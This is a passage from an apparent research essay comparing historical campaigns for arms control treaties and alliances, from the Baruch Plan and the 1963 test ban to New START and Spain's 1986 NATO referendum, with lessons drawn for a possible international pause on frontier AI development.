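Americans supported international ownership of atomic plants but consistently opposed sharing the atomic "secret" with any country. They also came to doubt that the Soviet Union would cooperate. Baruch understood these attitudes better than the supporters of control did, according to Graham, and used them to defend terms that were "almost non-negotiable". In Putnam's terms, the deals Americans would accept probably did not overlap with those Moscow would accept. More campaigning in the United States could not have changed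 what Stalin would sign. More generous terms might have won his agreement, but they would have been harder to defend at home, and it is unknown whether he would have accepted any that involved foreign inspection.

It is also unclear how hard Baruch tried to reach an agreement. Lilienthal recorded in his diary that Baruch's staff had no hope of one and talked of preparing Americans for a Russian refusal. When a colleague discussed ending the talks, Baruch answered, "We must go on until the people generally come to the opinion we have." The British physicist Patrick Blackett later called the plan a diplomatic victory because the Soviet refusal made Moscow look like the only obstacle to peace. Blackett was a harsh critic of the plan, and Baruch could have expected a refusal and still made the offer in good faith. But a government can also use a public campaign for an agreement to put the blame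 on the other side if talks fail.

The scientists' work reached fewer people than one might expect. Only 45 per cent of Americans had heard of the Baruch Plan, compared with 77 per cent for the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Those who had heard of the plan were almost 10 percentage points more supportive of international control than the general public, but this may be because supporters paid more attention.

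Public support for an agreement survived the failure of the talks. In early 1950, 49 per cent of Americans wanted to try again for an agreement with Russia before trying to build a hydrogen bomb. After Truman announced that he would build one, 69 per cent favoured trying for an agreement that covered both atomic and hydrogen bombs. Some of the 20-point rise must be because the second question did not involve delaying the hydrogen bomb. Public support did not change the Soviet position, and the UN commission was dissolved that year.

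### Kennedy's test ban

By the late 1950s nuclear weapons had become a health worry. Open-air tests spread radioactive fallout, which turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States in 1959, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Parents could understand this danger without knowing anything about missiles. *From Activism to Apathy* cites press coverage from the time, including a two-part Saturday Evening Post article from 1959 called "Fallout: The Silent Killer". Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which campaigned against the tests.

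John F. Kennedy wanted a ban mainly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. Cousins became his unofficial go-between with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whom he met twice. Wittner's *Looking Back* reports that Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a speech calling for an end to the Cold War, and drafted a version of it.

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy said that total war "makes no sense" in the nuclear age, announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. According to Goodby, who worked on the negotiations and describes them in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, the speech deeply moved Khrushchev, and the Soviet government broadcast a translation and let its newspapers print it. Three weeks later Khrushchev said he could accept a ban that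 left out underground tests. The negotiators finished in July after 12 days, using a text that American officials had drafted the year before.

Kennedy then had to persuade the Senate. He defended the treaty on television and set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which Cousins ran largely behind the scenes. Cousins planned the campaign with White House officials and debated the physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent, on television. Other opponents warned that the treaty would strengthen communist governments. One, quoted in Christianity Today's *Test Ban*, predicted that it would keep the United States in second place in nuclear technology.

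The most dangerous potential opponents were the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. In early July each had judged that a limited test ban was not in the national interest, as their chairman told Kennedy's National Security Council. They supported the ban after Kennedy agreed to four safeguards: the United States would continue underground tests, keep its weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests and improve its ability to detect Soviet cheating. Senators who worried about looking weak could then cite the military's approval.

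Kennedy also assured the Senate leaders of both parties in writing, at their suggestion, that the treaty was "not only safe but necessary". The Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and a majority of Republican senators backed it, according to the Council for a Livable World's *Nuclear Test Ban Anniversary* (2009). The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963) reported that the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, after defeating opponents' proposed reservations.

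Cousins had hoped to end nuclear testing and begin disarmament, but under the safeguards, testing continued below ground. A treaty that also banned underground tests did not follow until 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999.

### Did Kennedy turn the public round?

*Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) was published on 8 July, before the Moscow talks began. It reported that 73 per cent favoured a test ban agreement with the Russians, 17 per cent opposed one and 10 per cent were unsure. The Democratic National Committee reprinted the result. Some accounts nonetheless describe a near-miraculous change in public opinion that year. Common Dreams (2013) claims that polls in August showed 80 per cent of the public opposed to the treaty, which is very hard to believe given the Harris result.

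Mail is also a poor guide to public support. Shortly after the talks ended, the White House said that public reaction was running more than 40 to 1 in favour, according to Realtime 1960s' *Harriman nuclear test ban received in Moscow with real rejoicing*. But people who write to a president after a speech are mostly those it pleased or enraged, and the White House chose to release the figure. We can't tell whether the summer's campaign raised support without a later poll that repeats Harris's question.

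Some of the 73 per cent support in July 1963 was also conditional. 47 per cent approved without qualification, while 26 per cent set terms such as inspections or Russia keeping its word. And 82 per cent approved of Kennedy's earlier decision to resume American tests after the Soviets resumed theirs.

In the surveys from 1946 to 1963 that Graham collected, an average of 60 per cent of Americans supported continued nuclear testing and 28 per cent opposed it, yet people also solidly supported a ban that bound both sides. Graham thinks these attitudes were consistent because Americans mostly rejected stopping alone but liked the idea of stopping together with the Soviet Union. Campaigners who pressed for an American halt because of fallout were therefore promoting the less popular idea, and may have obscured how much support there was for a treaty. Advocates of an AI pause could easily make the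 same mistake by calling for one country to pause alone.

Graham also doubts that fallout explains much of the public's support. In Harris's survey, only 10 per cent of respondents gave it as their reason, slightly fewer than the 11 per cent who wanted to end the risk of atomic war. History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored* argues instead that protest over fallout forced governments to act, and it cites well-placed officials. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, credited "persistent pressure" from leaders and movements around the world, and Kennedy's science adviser gave most of the credit to SANE and other campaigners.

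I think both accounts can be partly right. A frightened minority with famous supporters can get a president to consider an issue, even if most voters back the eventual treaty for other reasons. Eisenhower cited public fear of radiation when he ordered a study of a test ban in 1956. The personal health argument seems to have done more to start negotiations than to win majority support for the treaty.

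### Which differences mattered

| | Polls early on | Later polls | Opposition party | Other governments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | None | None | Left out of the negotiation | Had signed | Senate rejected it twice |
| UN Charter | Over 70% for a post-war union (wartime, exact date unclear) | 81% for a world organisation with police power | Helped to negotiate | Had signed | 89–2 |
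| Atomic energy | 70–79% for negotiations | 69% for trying again (1950) | No treaty to vote on | Soviet Union refused | No agreement |
| Test ban | 73% for a ban | No comparable poll | Its Senate leader backed the treaty | Had signed | 80–19 |

High public support was not enough to secure an agreement. The atomic energy plan had the support of at least 70 per cent of the public in 1946, but it led only to talks, and it failed. Graham proposes that support at this level makes the political system act and deters opponents. His rule fits the two successes reasonably well, but he drew it partly from these same cases.

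How presidents treated the people who could block them plausibly mattered a great deal. Roosevelt gave leading Republicans a share in the UN Charter before it was finished. Kennedy agreed to safeguards in return for the Joint Chiefs' support. Wilson offered his opponents nothing and asked the public to punish them. Haynes and Ignatieff instead credit the 1945 success mainly to the State Department's work with private groups, and see no evidence that differences between the League's covenant and the Charter explain the two outcomes. I'm less sure that those differences can be ruled out, because Wilson's opponents objected above all to a standing promise to defend other countries, whereas the Charter gave the United States a veto over any military action the Security Council might order.

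Historians cannot separate most of the other explanations. Roosevelt had the pamphlets, the Republican delegates and a world war in his favor at the same time. Kennedy's campaign came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both leaders and presumably many voters. The campaigns reached every part of the country, so historians have no region without a campaign to use for comparison.

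The 1963 case allows a comparison of two possible treaties under the same president, with the same public and the same memory of Cuba. Kennedy would have preferred a ban on all tests, including underground ones, and Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year to police it. Kennedy believed the Senate would never accept so few after American negotiators had recently asked for twenty, and Goodby thinks he was right. Only the narrower treaty, which allowed underground tests and needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, was ratified. A pause on training frontier AI would probably need inspectors, as the full ban did.

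## Why did some later arms treaties pass the US Senate while others failed?

The treaties that passed differed most clearly from those that failed in how presidents dealt with undecided senators from the other party, and in who controlled the timing of the vote. A treaty can pass even if it allows foreign inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved in 1997, had the most intrusive inspections negotiated up to that time. Public support doesn't explain the results either, since polls found that 84 per cent of Americans favoured that convention and 82 per cent favoured the nuclear test ban that the Senate rejected in 1999.

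### SALT II and the Committee on the Present Danger

Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, the second treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It would have capped each side at a total of 2,250 long-range bombers and launchers for long-range missiles until 1985. The United States already had slightly fewer, but the Soviet Union would have had to scrap about 250, probably old ones.

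Carter's officials began campaigning for SALT II in April, before the negotiators had finished. Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* describes the opening speeches by the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in Chicago and Defense Secretary Harold Brown in New York. Brown said the treaty would save $30 billion over ten years compared with having no treaty. Officials also spoke at smaller venues. In September, Barry Schneider of the government's arms control agency took part in a debate in the Vassar College chapel, sponsored by the local League of Women Voters. He called SALT II "the most important treaty since NATO", according to Vassar (1979).

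His opponent, Charles Kupperman, came from the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group founded in 1976 to warn that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in arms. Its leaders included Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator. Critics of SALT II argued that it left the Soviet Union with bigger and more powerful missiles and gave America nothing in return. They also worried about cheating, because the CIA had just lost the bases in Iran it used to monitor Soviet missile tests. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) added that Carter was reusing Richard Nixon's arguments for the previous agreement.

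The two sides in the SALT II debate also disagreed about the polls. Harris surveys between 1977 and 1979 found that 67 to 80 per cent of Americans wanted a new agreement to limit nuclear arms. But a CBS/New York Times poll in January 1979 indicated that most people didn't know which countries were taking part in the talks. A poll commissioned by the Committee on the Present Danger in March found that a large majority knew nothing of substance about the treaty's terms. The same month, Nitze and a colleague wrote to the Washington Post about a study of public attitudes in a letter titled "Polls Apart", according to the Hoover Institution's *Committee on the Present Danger records, 1976-1992*. *Public Opinion Poll on SALT II*, on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, warned that polls can be "simply an advertising technique" before criticising a Harris poll in detail.

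Schlafly's side had an interest in saying so, but the Committee had found a real weakness. Joe Biden, then a senator, joked that half the people didn't know the difference between SALT and pepper. People could sincerely want limits on missiles without knowing who was negotiating them or having an opinion about coded signals from missile tests, one of the last points in dispute. The Harris figures measured a general wish for limits, not support for the specific terms that critics were attacking.

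Even strong supporters of arms control were lukewarm about SALT II. FAS (1979) reported that a majority of the Federation of American Scientists' members backed the treaty without conditions, but that most of that majority viewed it "with dismay". Another 20 per cent of members wanted a promise that the next treaty would be better, 14 per cent wanted changes to this one, and 12 per cent wanted the government to avoid firm commitments to the MX, a large new missile. A president can easily lose the support of one group of doubters by making concessions to another, and Brown was meanwhile reassuring hawks that SALT II left room for new American weapons, including a mobile land-based missile.

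In April the Democratic whip in the Senate, Alan Cranston, counted 50 senators who supported the treaty or leaned that way, 30 who opposed it or leaned against it, and 20 who were undecided. Carter therefore needed 17 of the undecided senators, while his opponents needed four. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told senators that summer not to expect a better deal through amendments. *S.A.L.T. push in Senate* reports that the Republican leader, Howard Baker, had already said he could not support the treaty as it stood. In 1963, the Republican leader had supported Kennedy's treaty.

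The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979) records its hearings on the treaty in July and August. The committee approved the treaty that autumn by 9 votes to 6, according to FAS's *Foreign Relations Committee Approves SALT II by 9-6* (1979). That was 60 per cent, less than the two-thirds Carter would need in the full Senate.

Relations with Moscow were already souring, and Smith's *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* names the Soviet arms build-up and interventions in Africa as two causes. Soviet troops then invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to put the SALT II treaty aside, and senators never voted on it. Arms Control Today was still asking Carter and his challenger, Ronald Reagan, that year whether they favoured ratifying it.

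Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, blames SALT II's failure on strong domestic opposition and does not mention the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The committee vote and Cranston's count partly support him, because the treaty was in trouble well before the invasion in December. But enough senators were undecided in April for the vote to go either way. Nobody can say whether the Committee on the Present Danger had already won the debate by Christmas or had only prolonged it until the invasion decided the outcome.

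### How the chemical weapons treaty got through

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Bill Clinton submitted it to the Senate in November 1993 and did not win the vote until April 1997, even though it had looked like a much easier case. Officials under Reagan and George H. W. Bush had negotiated it, and chemical companies and senior military officers supported it. Congress had ordered the destruction of America's own chemical arsenal in 1985, so the treaty mostly required other countries to do the same.

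The fullest account is *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) by Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, who worked for ratification. They blame Clinton for much of the delay. He let the treaty sit for a year while Democrats still controlled the Senate. After Republicans won the 1994 elections, Jesse Helms, who firmly opposed the treaty, became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. Clinton also made little use of the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, which killed a dozen people and injured thousands.

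Clinton's first attempt to get the treaty through the Senate collapsed in September 1996. Senators had agreed to vote by the 14th. A conservative think tank, the Center for Security Policy, had been sending them a stream of faxes attacking the treaty, and former Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger brought a list of more than 50 former officials who opposed it. The White House sent the head of the arms control agency to answer him, not a cabinet member. Then Bob Dole, Clinton's opponent in the presidential race, warned senators against "illusory" agreements. The administration saw no sign of the votes it needed and asked Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, to withdraw the treaty.

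Hungary's ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 31 October 1996 did more than any speech to revive it in the Senate. Hungary was the 65th country to ratify, so the convention would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. If the United States stayed out, American chemical companies would face trade penalties. Even so, officials four times rescheduled their meeting to consider a campaign plan before holding it in mid-December, according to *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC* (Parachini, 1997).

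The Clinton administration then moved quickly. The new Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, promoted the Chemical Weapons Convention on television and appeared in Texas with former President Bush and his Secretary of State, James Baker. Clinton held a White House event on 4 April with Baker and General Colin Powell, and announced that 17 retired commanders backed ratification. More than 20 private groups formed the Poison Gas Task Force to coordinate their efforts. Supporters sent information packs to more than 800 editorial writers and booked experts on at least 72 radio shows. By the end, 102 newspapers had published 171 editorials in favour of the treaty, and nine had published 17 against it.

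All this time the administration was bargaining in private, because Helms would not let the treaty out of his committee and Lott would not overrule him. Clinton ended up agreeing to a great deal:

- He accepted 28 conditions on how the United States would carry out the treaty.
- He merged three foreign policy agencies into the State Department, which Helms had wanted since 1995. Clinton had vetoed a milder version a year earlier.
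- He promised to submit changes to two other arms treaties for the Senate's approval.
- He gave Helms's committee a say over how America paid its debts to the United Nations.
- He told Lott in writing that he would be prepared to withdraw if other countries abused parts of the convention to spread chemical weapons.

Clinton denied that the merger was part of a trade. His national security adviser, Samuel Berger, told reporters, "If I were sitting where you were, I wouldn't believe it."

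One of the 28 conditions bars inspectors from taking samples out of the United States for analysis. Krepon and colleagues call it truly damaging, because China, Russia or Iran could demand the same and make cheating harder to prove. Senators could attach a similar condition to an AI agreement, barring inspectors from taking records from American data centres out of the country.

Two days before the vote, the White House was still 14 votes short of the 67 it needed and counted only eight Republicans as firmly in favour. On 23 April Dole changed his mind and endorsed the treaty, saying that the conditions had dealt with his main concerns. The next day Lott said the country was "marginally better off" with it. Senators defeated five amendments that would have wrecked the treaty, two of them by only 56 to 44, and then approved it by 74 to 26. Republicans split 29 to 26 in favour.

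### Who outspent whom?

Krepon and colleagues complained that groups supporting the treaty "often felt out-gunned and outspent by opponents". But a few months later Parachini, who had chaired the Poison Gas Task Force and contributed to their account, wrote that supporters had "outgunned" the opposition in 1997.

The two statements are easier to reconcile if the first is mostly about 1996, when opponents dominated the argument. Charitable foundations also gave little money for work on chemical weapons, while groups hostile to arms control kept their funding. But neither account gives spending totals, and the available counts are mixed. The Center for Security Policy sent 26 faxes against the task force's 18, while newspaper editorials favoured the treaty ten to one. The complaint also leaves out the advocacy groups' rich ally, the chemical industry, which lobbied senators, organised letters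 and phone calls, and paid for an advertisement in a newspaper that covers Congress.

The figure of 84 per cent support needs similar care. Krepon and colleagues call the poll "independent" in one chapter, but explain in another that the task force commissioned it and that the task force's chairman drafted the questions with one of the polling firms. The firms had ties to different parties, which gave the result some credibility with Republicans, but the pollsters asked people whether they wanted a treaty banning chemical weapons, and few would say no. Opponents announced that their own poll of 900 Americans, by the Republican pollster Frank Luntz, showed overwhelming opposition to a "flawed" convention.

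The supporters' poll may still have mattered. Helms dropped some of his demands because of it, according to an administration official rather than Helms himself.

### The same president loses in 1999

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which Clinton signed in 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that Kennedy's treaty allowed. In a poll reported in July 1999, 82 per cent of Americans favoured approving it after hearing its purpose, as did 79 per cent of conservative Republicans.

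Parachini compared the two treaties in 1997, before the outcome of the second was known. He warned that the test ban had no recent Republican president behind it, no industry with a stake in it and no deadline. It could not take effect until 44 named countries had ratified it, including India, Pakistan and North Korea, so opponents could always say there was no hurry. But he also expected Clinton to campaign hard from the start, and thought Republicans facing re-election would find it difficult to oppose such a popular treaty. He identified the obstacles correctly but overestimated how much the treaty's popularity would help.

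For more than two years, Helms refused to hold a hearing on the treaty. Then, at the start of October 1999, Lott announced a quick vote, and Democrats who had been demanding action accepted his date. Newsday argued that Lott chose the date because he had worked out that the treaty would lose. Newsday supported the treaty, but its account is consistent with the Senate's vote to reject it.

The government had many endorsements. The State Department's International Information Programs' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) is a fact sheet dated 8 October, five days before the vote. It quotes the serving chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two of his predecessors, names 32 Nobel laureates in physics, and collects editorials from 18 newspapers. Several editorials complained about the rush, and the San Francisco Chronicle said the public had barely noticed the debate.

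The Senate argued over questions that no pollster had explained to the 82 per cent. Helwich (2011), in *Nuclear Weapons After the Cold War*, says these included whether laboratories could keep old warheads reliable without exploding any, and whether monitors could detect small secret tests. He argues that technical language and restricted access to official debates narrowed the public discussion of nuclear policy in this period. The retired generals and physicists could have spent months answering those questions for undecided senators, but they had only about a week.

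On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against, leaving it 19 short of the 67 votes it needed. Richard Lugar and John McCain, the Republicans who had done most to pass the chemical convention, both voted no. More time might not have changed their votes, since Parachini had noted that in four earlier votes neither man supported an end to nuclear testing. But it could have let Clinton put off the vote, as he did in 1996, and try again after an election.

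### New START and the quiet approach

Barack Obama signed New START with Russia in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and expired in 2026. The Senate approved it on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, although the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, and his deputy, Jon Kyl, both opposed it.

Reif, an analyst at a group that campaigned for the treaty, gives several reasons it passed. Obama could count on 58 senators and needed nine Republican votes. Vice President Biden led private talks with undecided senators, and he and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton lobbied their former Senate colleagues. Serving and retired military officers, intelligence officials and former officials from both parties also lobbied senators, in public and in private. Their support made it easier for a Republican to defy McConnell.

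John Kerry, who now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, held 12 hearings and called more Republican witnesses than Democratic ones. He delayed the committee's vote until September to win over two Republican members, Bob Corker and Johnny Isakson. Corker and Lugar then wrote the resolution approving the treaty, and the committee passed it 14 to 4. Roosevelt had given Republicans a similar role in the UN Charter, but he brought them in while the text could still be changed.

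The main concession made to win votes was a commitment to modernise America's nuclear weapons complex. Kyl wanted it, and the administration negotiated with him for months. On 15 November he said there wasn't enough time left that year to deal with the treaty, but Obama pressed on without him. Reif thinks the months with Kyl were still useful, because by then the administration had met every plausible Republican objection and could win over other senators, particularly Corker and Lamar Alexander. The bargain was awkward for people who had backed the treaty because they wanted fewer nuclear weapons, and some of them disliked all the compromising.

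The treaty never became a political issue outside Washington, and Reif counts this as an advantage because it left Republican senators largely free to vote as they pleased. Activists, including religious groups, worked in states such as Tennessee and Maine, where local newspapers published favorable editorials, but they were trying to reach a few senators rather than publicize the treaty widely. Supporters were also lucky that a large spending bill failed in December, which freed about two weeks of the Senate's time.

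### Did the public campaigns decide anything?

| | SALT II (1979) | Chemical weapons (1997) | Test ban (1999) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public support | 67–80% for an agreement in general | 84%, in a poll that supporters commissioned | 82%, once told its purpose | No poll among Reif's reasons |
| Salience | Much debate, little knowledge of terms | Low until the final weeks | Low | Low outside Washington |
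| Presidential effort | Speeches from April 1979 | Almost none until December 1996, then intense | Little groundwork, then a late rush | Eight months, much of it private |
| Opposition | Committee on the Present Danger; Republican leader opposed the text | Helms, Kyl and the Center for Security Policy | Helms, Lott and Kyl | McConnell and Kyl |
| Endorsers | Mainly Carter's own officials | Chemical industry, retired commanders, Bush, Dole | Joint Chiefs chairman, Nobel laureates | Military leaders, former officials of both parties |
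| Side payments | Room for new American missiles | 28 conditions, State Department merger | Earlier funding for weapons laboratories | Nuclear modernisation |
| Timing | Ran into an election year | Fixed deadline, just after an election | Opponents chose the date | Last weeks of the session |
| Outside events | Loss of Iranian bases, invasion of Afghanistan | Tokyo gas attack, little used | Clinton's impeachment trial that winter | Failed spending bill freed up time |
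| Result | No vote | 74–26 | 48–51 | 71–26 |

The most useful comparison is between the Senate votes on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and the test ban treaty in 1999. The president, the majority leader and the committee chairman were the same, generals endorsed both treaties, and the polls were two points apart. The test ban still got 26 fewer votes, a gap that national support can't explain. It also counts against Graham's rule, published ten years before the vote, that support of 70 per cent or more deters opponents, because most of the treaty's opponents were not deterred.

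The Chemical Weapons Convention failed in 1996, when opponents had the advantage in faxes, famous names and newspaper columns, and passed in 1997, when supporters had more of all three. This comparison gives campaigners a better case, but by the second attempt the election was also over, a deadline was approaching, and Clinton had begun giving Helms and Lott what they wanted. Several undecided Republicans told Clinton that they were waiting to see how Lott would vote, which suggests they were not worried about public opinion. Senator Connie Mack of Florida voted against the treaty even though supporters had sent him 13 favourable editorials from eight newspapers in his state and pointed out that no Florida paper had opposed it.

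The campaign probably had more influence on the White House. As late as March 1997, some of Clinton's political advisers doubted that the treaty was worth his time. Krepon and colleagues argue that the poll and the editorials helped convince them that it could benefit him. They are judging their own work, but the claim is modest and plausible, and it matters because Clinton's personal effort came so late. When a government already wants an agreement, outside groups may help most by persuading its leader to work for it.

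The chemical industry's support is harder to copy than a poll. Companies lobbied for inspections of their own factories because they would have lost foreign sales if the United States had stayed outside the treaty. The test ban gave companies no similar incentive. An AI agreement could create one if its members restricted trade in chips or AI services with countries that refused to join, though companies might decide that a pause would cost them more than the lost trade.

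Looking only at these four treaties also leaves out agreements that presidents never pursued. Miller points out that Nixon did not seek a ban on missiles with multiple warheads in the first SALT talks, partly because his Defense Secretary and the Joint Chiefs opposed it and he thought winning their support would require giving up too much. As a result, there was no such ban for the Senate to vote on or the public to support.

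## How have campaigns fared in other countries and in coalitions of states?

European governments have pushed through security policies that much of the public opposed. NATO based new nuclear missiles in Western Europe in the 1980s despite enormous protests, and Spain's prime minister won a referendum on NATO membership after trailing in newspaper polls. Smaller states working with campaign groups have also written treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons without the largest powers. The landmine ban changed what many armies did, but the nuclear ban has so far not removed any warheads. A frontier AI pause without the United States and China would resemble the nuclear ban more than the landmine ban.

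### Missiles with an offer attached

In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a nuclear missile that could hit Western European targets in six minutes. Cary (2019), in *Helmut Schmidt, Euromissiles, and the Peace Movement*, counts nearly 400 in place before NATO installed any comparable weapon. West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, worried that the United States would not risk one of its own cities to save a German city.

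NATO responded in December 1979 by deciding to base 572 American cruise and ballistic missiles in Western Europe. It also offered to "halt, modify or reverse" the deployment in return for a concrete arms control agreement with Moscow (Lunn and Williams, 2019, *The Demise of the INF Treaty*). If talks failed, the first missiles would arrive in late 1983.

The offer let a minister tell doubters that the missiles would make Moscow negotiate, and that the Soviet Union could keep them out of Europe by scrapping its own. Without it, he would have had to argue that Europe needed more nuclear weapons.

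NATO governments disagreed about how generous the offer should sound. The West Germans and the Dutch wanted the 1979 text to say that NATO might need no missiles at all if the Soviets gave up theirs, hoping this would calm anti-nuclear feeling. According to Cary, Jimmy Carter's officials fought off such language because they feared it would raise unrealistic hopes and block the deployment. Ronald Reagan's officials concluded that a generous offer would help the deployment. In November 1981 Reagan proposed a "zero option", under which neither side would have any missiles of this type. His defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had argued a month earlier that a Soviet refusal would leave Europeans with "no alternative to modernization", meaning the new missiles.

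Critics called the zero option unserious because only the Soviets had anything to dismantle, and Weinberger's argument suggests the critics were partly right. But new leaders in Moscow were rethinking their position by 1985, and in 1987 the two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on roughly Reagan's terms. A proposal that a government makes partly for its own voters can still become a treaty if the other side changes its mind. Baruch's atomic plan had also put the blame for a refusal on Moscow, but it led to no agreement.

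The offer did not make the missiles popular. Time's *Disarming Threat to Stability* reported polls from before the missiles arrived, in which 39 per cent of West Germans opposed them, 29 per cent were in favour and the rest were undecided. In the Netherlands, 68 per cent were opposed. More than a million people across West Germany joined protests in the autumn of 1983, according to *The Nuclear Crisis, NATO's Double-Track Decision, and the Peace Movement*, by Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues. NATO still began deploying the missiles that November.

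### Eight staff in the Ministry of Defence

British ministers expected the arrival of cruise missiles to energise their opponents, above all the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND). Michael Heseltine, who became defence secretary in January 1983, proposed a special unit to explain nuclear policy to the public, which became Defence Secretariat 19 (DS19). It lasted from February to September 1983, employed eight people and cost about £142,000, according to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament. Its stated job was to advise Heseltine on how best to explain "the facts" about deterrence and multilateral disarmament.

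Opponents quickly questioned that description. Hansard's *Defence Secretariats 17 and 19* records that in March 1983 Lord Hatch asked in the Lords whether the government was spending public money on party propaganda, given that the Labour opposition was against nuclear arms. The minister, Lord Belstead, denied it. openDemocracy's *Pro-nuclear propaganda in 1983* claims that the unit's real task was to discredit CND and the women protesting at the Greenham Common air base. A timeline in Special Branch Files Project's *CND all files* adds that DS19 worked closely with the branch of the security service MI5 that was watching CND. Both accounts come from critics, and ministers had obvious reasons to prefer the milder description. But when the main parties disagree about a policy in an election year, a unit that explains one party's side will help that party, whatever its staff intend. Irish courts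 later stopped their government from spending public money on one side of a referendum.

It is hard to credit DS19 with much influence. The Conservatives won the June election, but openDemocracy attributes Labour's defeat mostly to a new centre party that split the vote, along with the economy and clever advertising. It also reports that Margaret Thatcher brought the election forward and persuaded the Americans to delay the first missiles, so that voters would see fewer reminders of them. If that is right, she thought keeping the missiles out of sight during the campaign was safer than relying on explaining them. CND held the largest demonstration in its history on 22 October, a month after DS19 closed.

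### Bonn and The Hague

In West Germany, the missiles had more support in the opposition than in Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's own party. The Christian Democrats and the liberal Free Democrats backed NATO's decision, while many of Schmidt's Social Democrats, including their chairman Willy Brandt, were sceptical. The Free Democrats left Schmidt's coalition in September 1982, and two weeks later parliament replaced him with the Christian Democrat Helmut Kohl. The coalition formally broke up over the budget, but Cary thinks the split over the missiles did much to bring Schmidt down. The missile policy survived because Kohl agreed with it.

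The Dutch prime minister, Dries van Agt, had no such majority. Several of his own Christian Democrat MPs would have withdrawn their support if he had accepted NATO's missile plan unconditionally, and polls suggested that if his government fell, the next one would be more critical of NATO. The Wilson Center's *Explaining Dutch Reservations About NATO's 1979 Dual-Track Decision* uses Dutch documents to show how he responded. He first asked NATO to halve the number of missiles, but Carter refused. In December 1979 he visited five allied capitals in a week to explain a compromise in which the Netherlands would endorse the plan but wait two years before deciding whether to accept the 48 missiles meant for it.

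When the two years were up, the talks had barely begun, so the Dutch postponed again. They postponed once more in June 1984, then accepted the missiles in November 1985. The missiles were due in 1988 but never arrived because of the INF Treaty.

Kohl's government could use the offer of talks to defend deployment, while the Dutch government used it as a reason to wait for the outcome. A government that promises to act only if negotiations fail should expect arguments about when they have failed. The delays also suited a divided Dutch public, since most people wanted their country to be a reliable member of NATO but a great many didn't want the missiles.

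### Spain's prime minister changes his mind

Felipe González opposed NATO when a centre-right government took Spain into it in May 1982. His Socialist Party promised a referendum and won the election that October. *El Referéndum sobre la permanencia de España en la OTAN* (Martínez Sánchez, 2011) reports polls from March 1983 in which 57 per cent of Spaniards had little or no enthusiasm for full integration into NATO and 13 per cent were in favour.

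That same month González spoke in support of the new missiles on a visit to West Germany. By October 1984 he was openly proposing that Spain stay in NATO, and he linked this to the country's application to join the European Community. In November 1985 he told a newspaper that his party had been wrong about the alliance. Most of his ministers wanted him to drop the referendum, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spain Votes to Remain in NATO*, but he felt honour-bound to hold it.

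He did get to write the question. The decree in BOE (1986), Spain's official gazette, asked voters whether it suited Spain to remain in the Atlantic Alliance on the terms the government had agreed. The terms were:

- Spain would not join NATO's integrated military structure.
- It would keep its ban on installing, storing or bringing in nuclear weapons.
- It would gradually reduce the American military presence on its soil.

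This let people who disliked American bases vote yes without feeling that they had switched sides. The question also avoided the term OTAN, the Spanish initials for NATO, which had appeared on opponents' leaflets for years.

The polls were inconsistent. In October 1985 El País found 46 per cent in favour of leaving, while the state polling institute, CIS, found 25 per cent. The table uses CIS and El País figures listed in Surf Wiki's *1986 Spanish NATO membership referendum*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. The last row shows the official result from Junta Electoral Central's *Resolución de 26 de marzo de 1986* (1986), expressed as a share of everyone entitled to vote.

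| Pollster | Date | Stay (%) | Leave (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIS | November 1983 | 15 | 44 |
| CIS | October 1985 | 30 | 25 |
| CIS | 18–25 January 1986 | 30 | 28 |
| El País | 2–4 February 1986 | 21 | 39 |
| El País | 28 February–3 March 1986 | 26 | 36 |
| CIS | 3–4 March 1986 | 27 | 35 |
| CIS | 10–11 March 1986 | 33 | 27 |
| Referendum | 12 March 1986 | 31 | 24 |

González won by 9.05 million votes to 6.87 million, on a turnout of 59 per cent. If the CIS figures are sound, the biggest change in opinion came between 1983 and late 1985, as he and his party gradually reversed their position. The official campaign lasted only two weeks. Support for staying dipped in early March and recovered in the final week.

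### Why Spaniards voted yes

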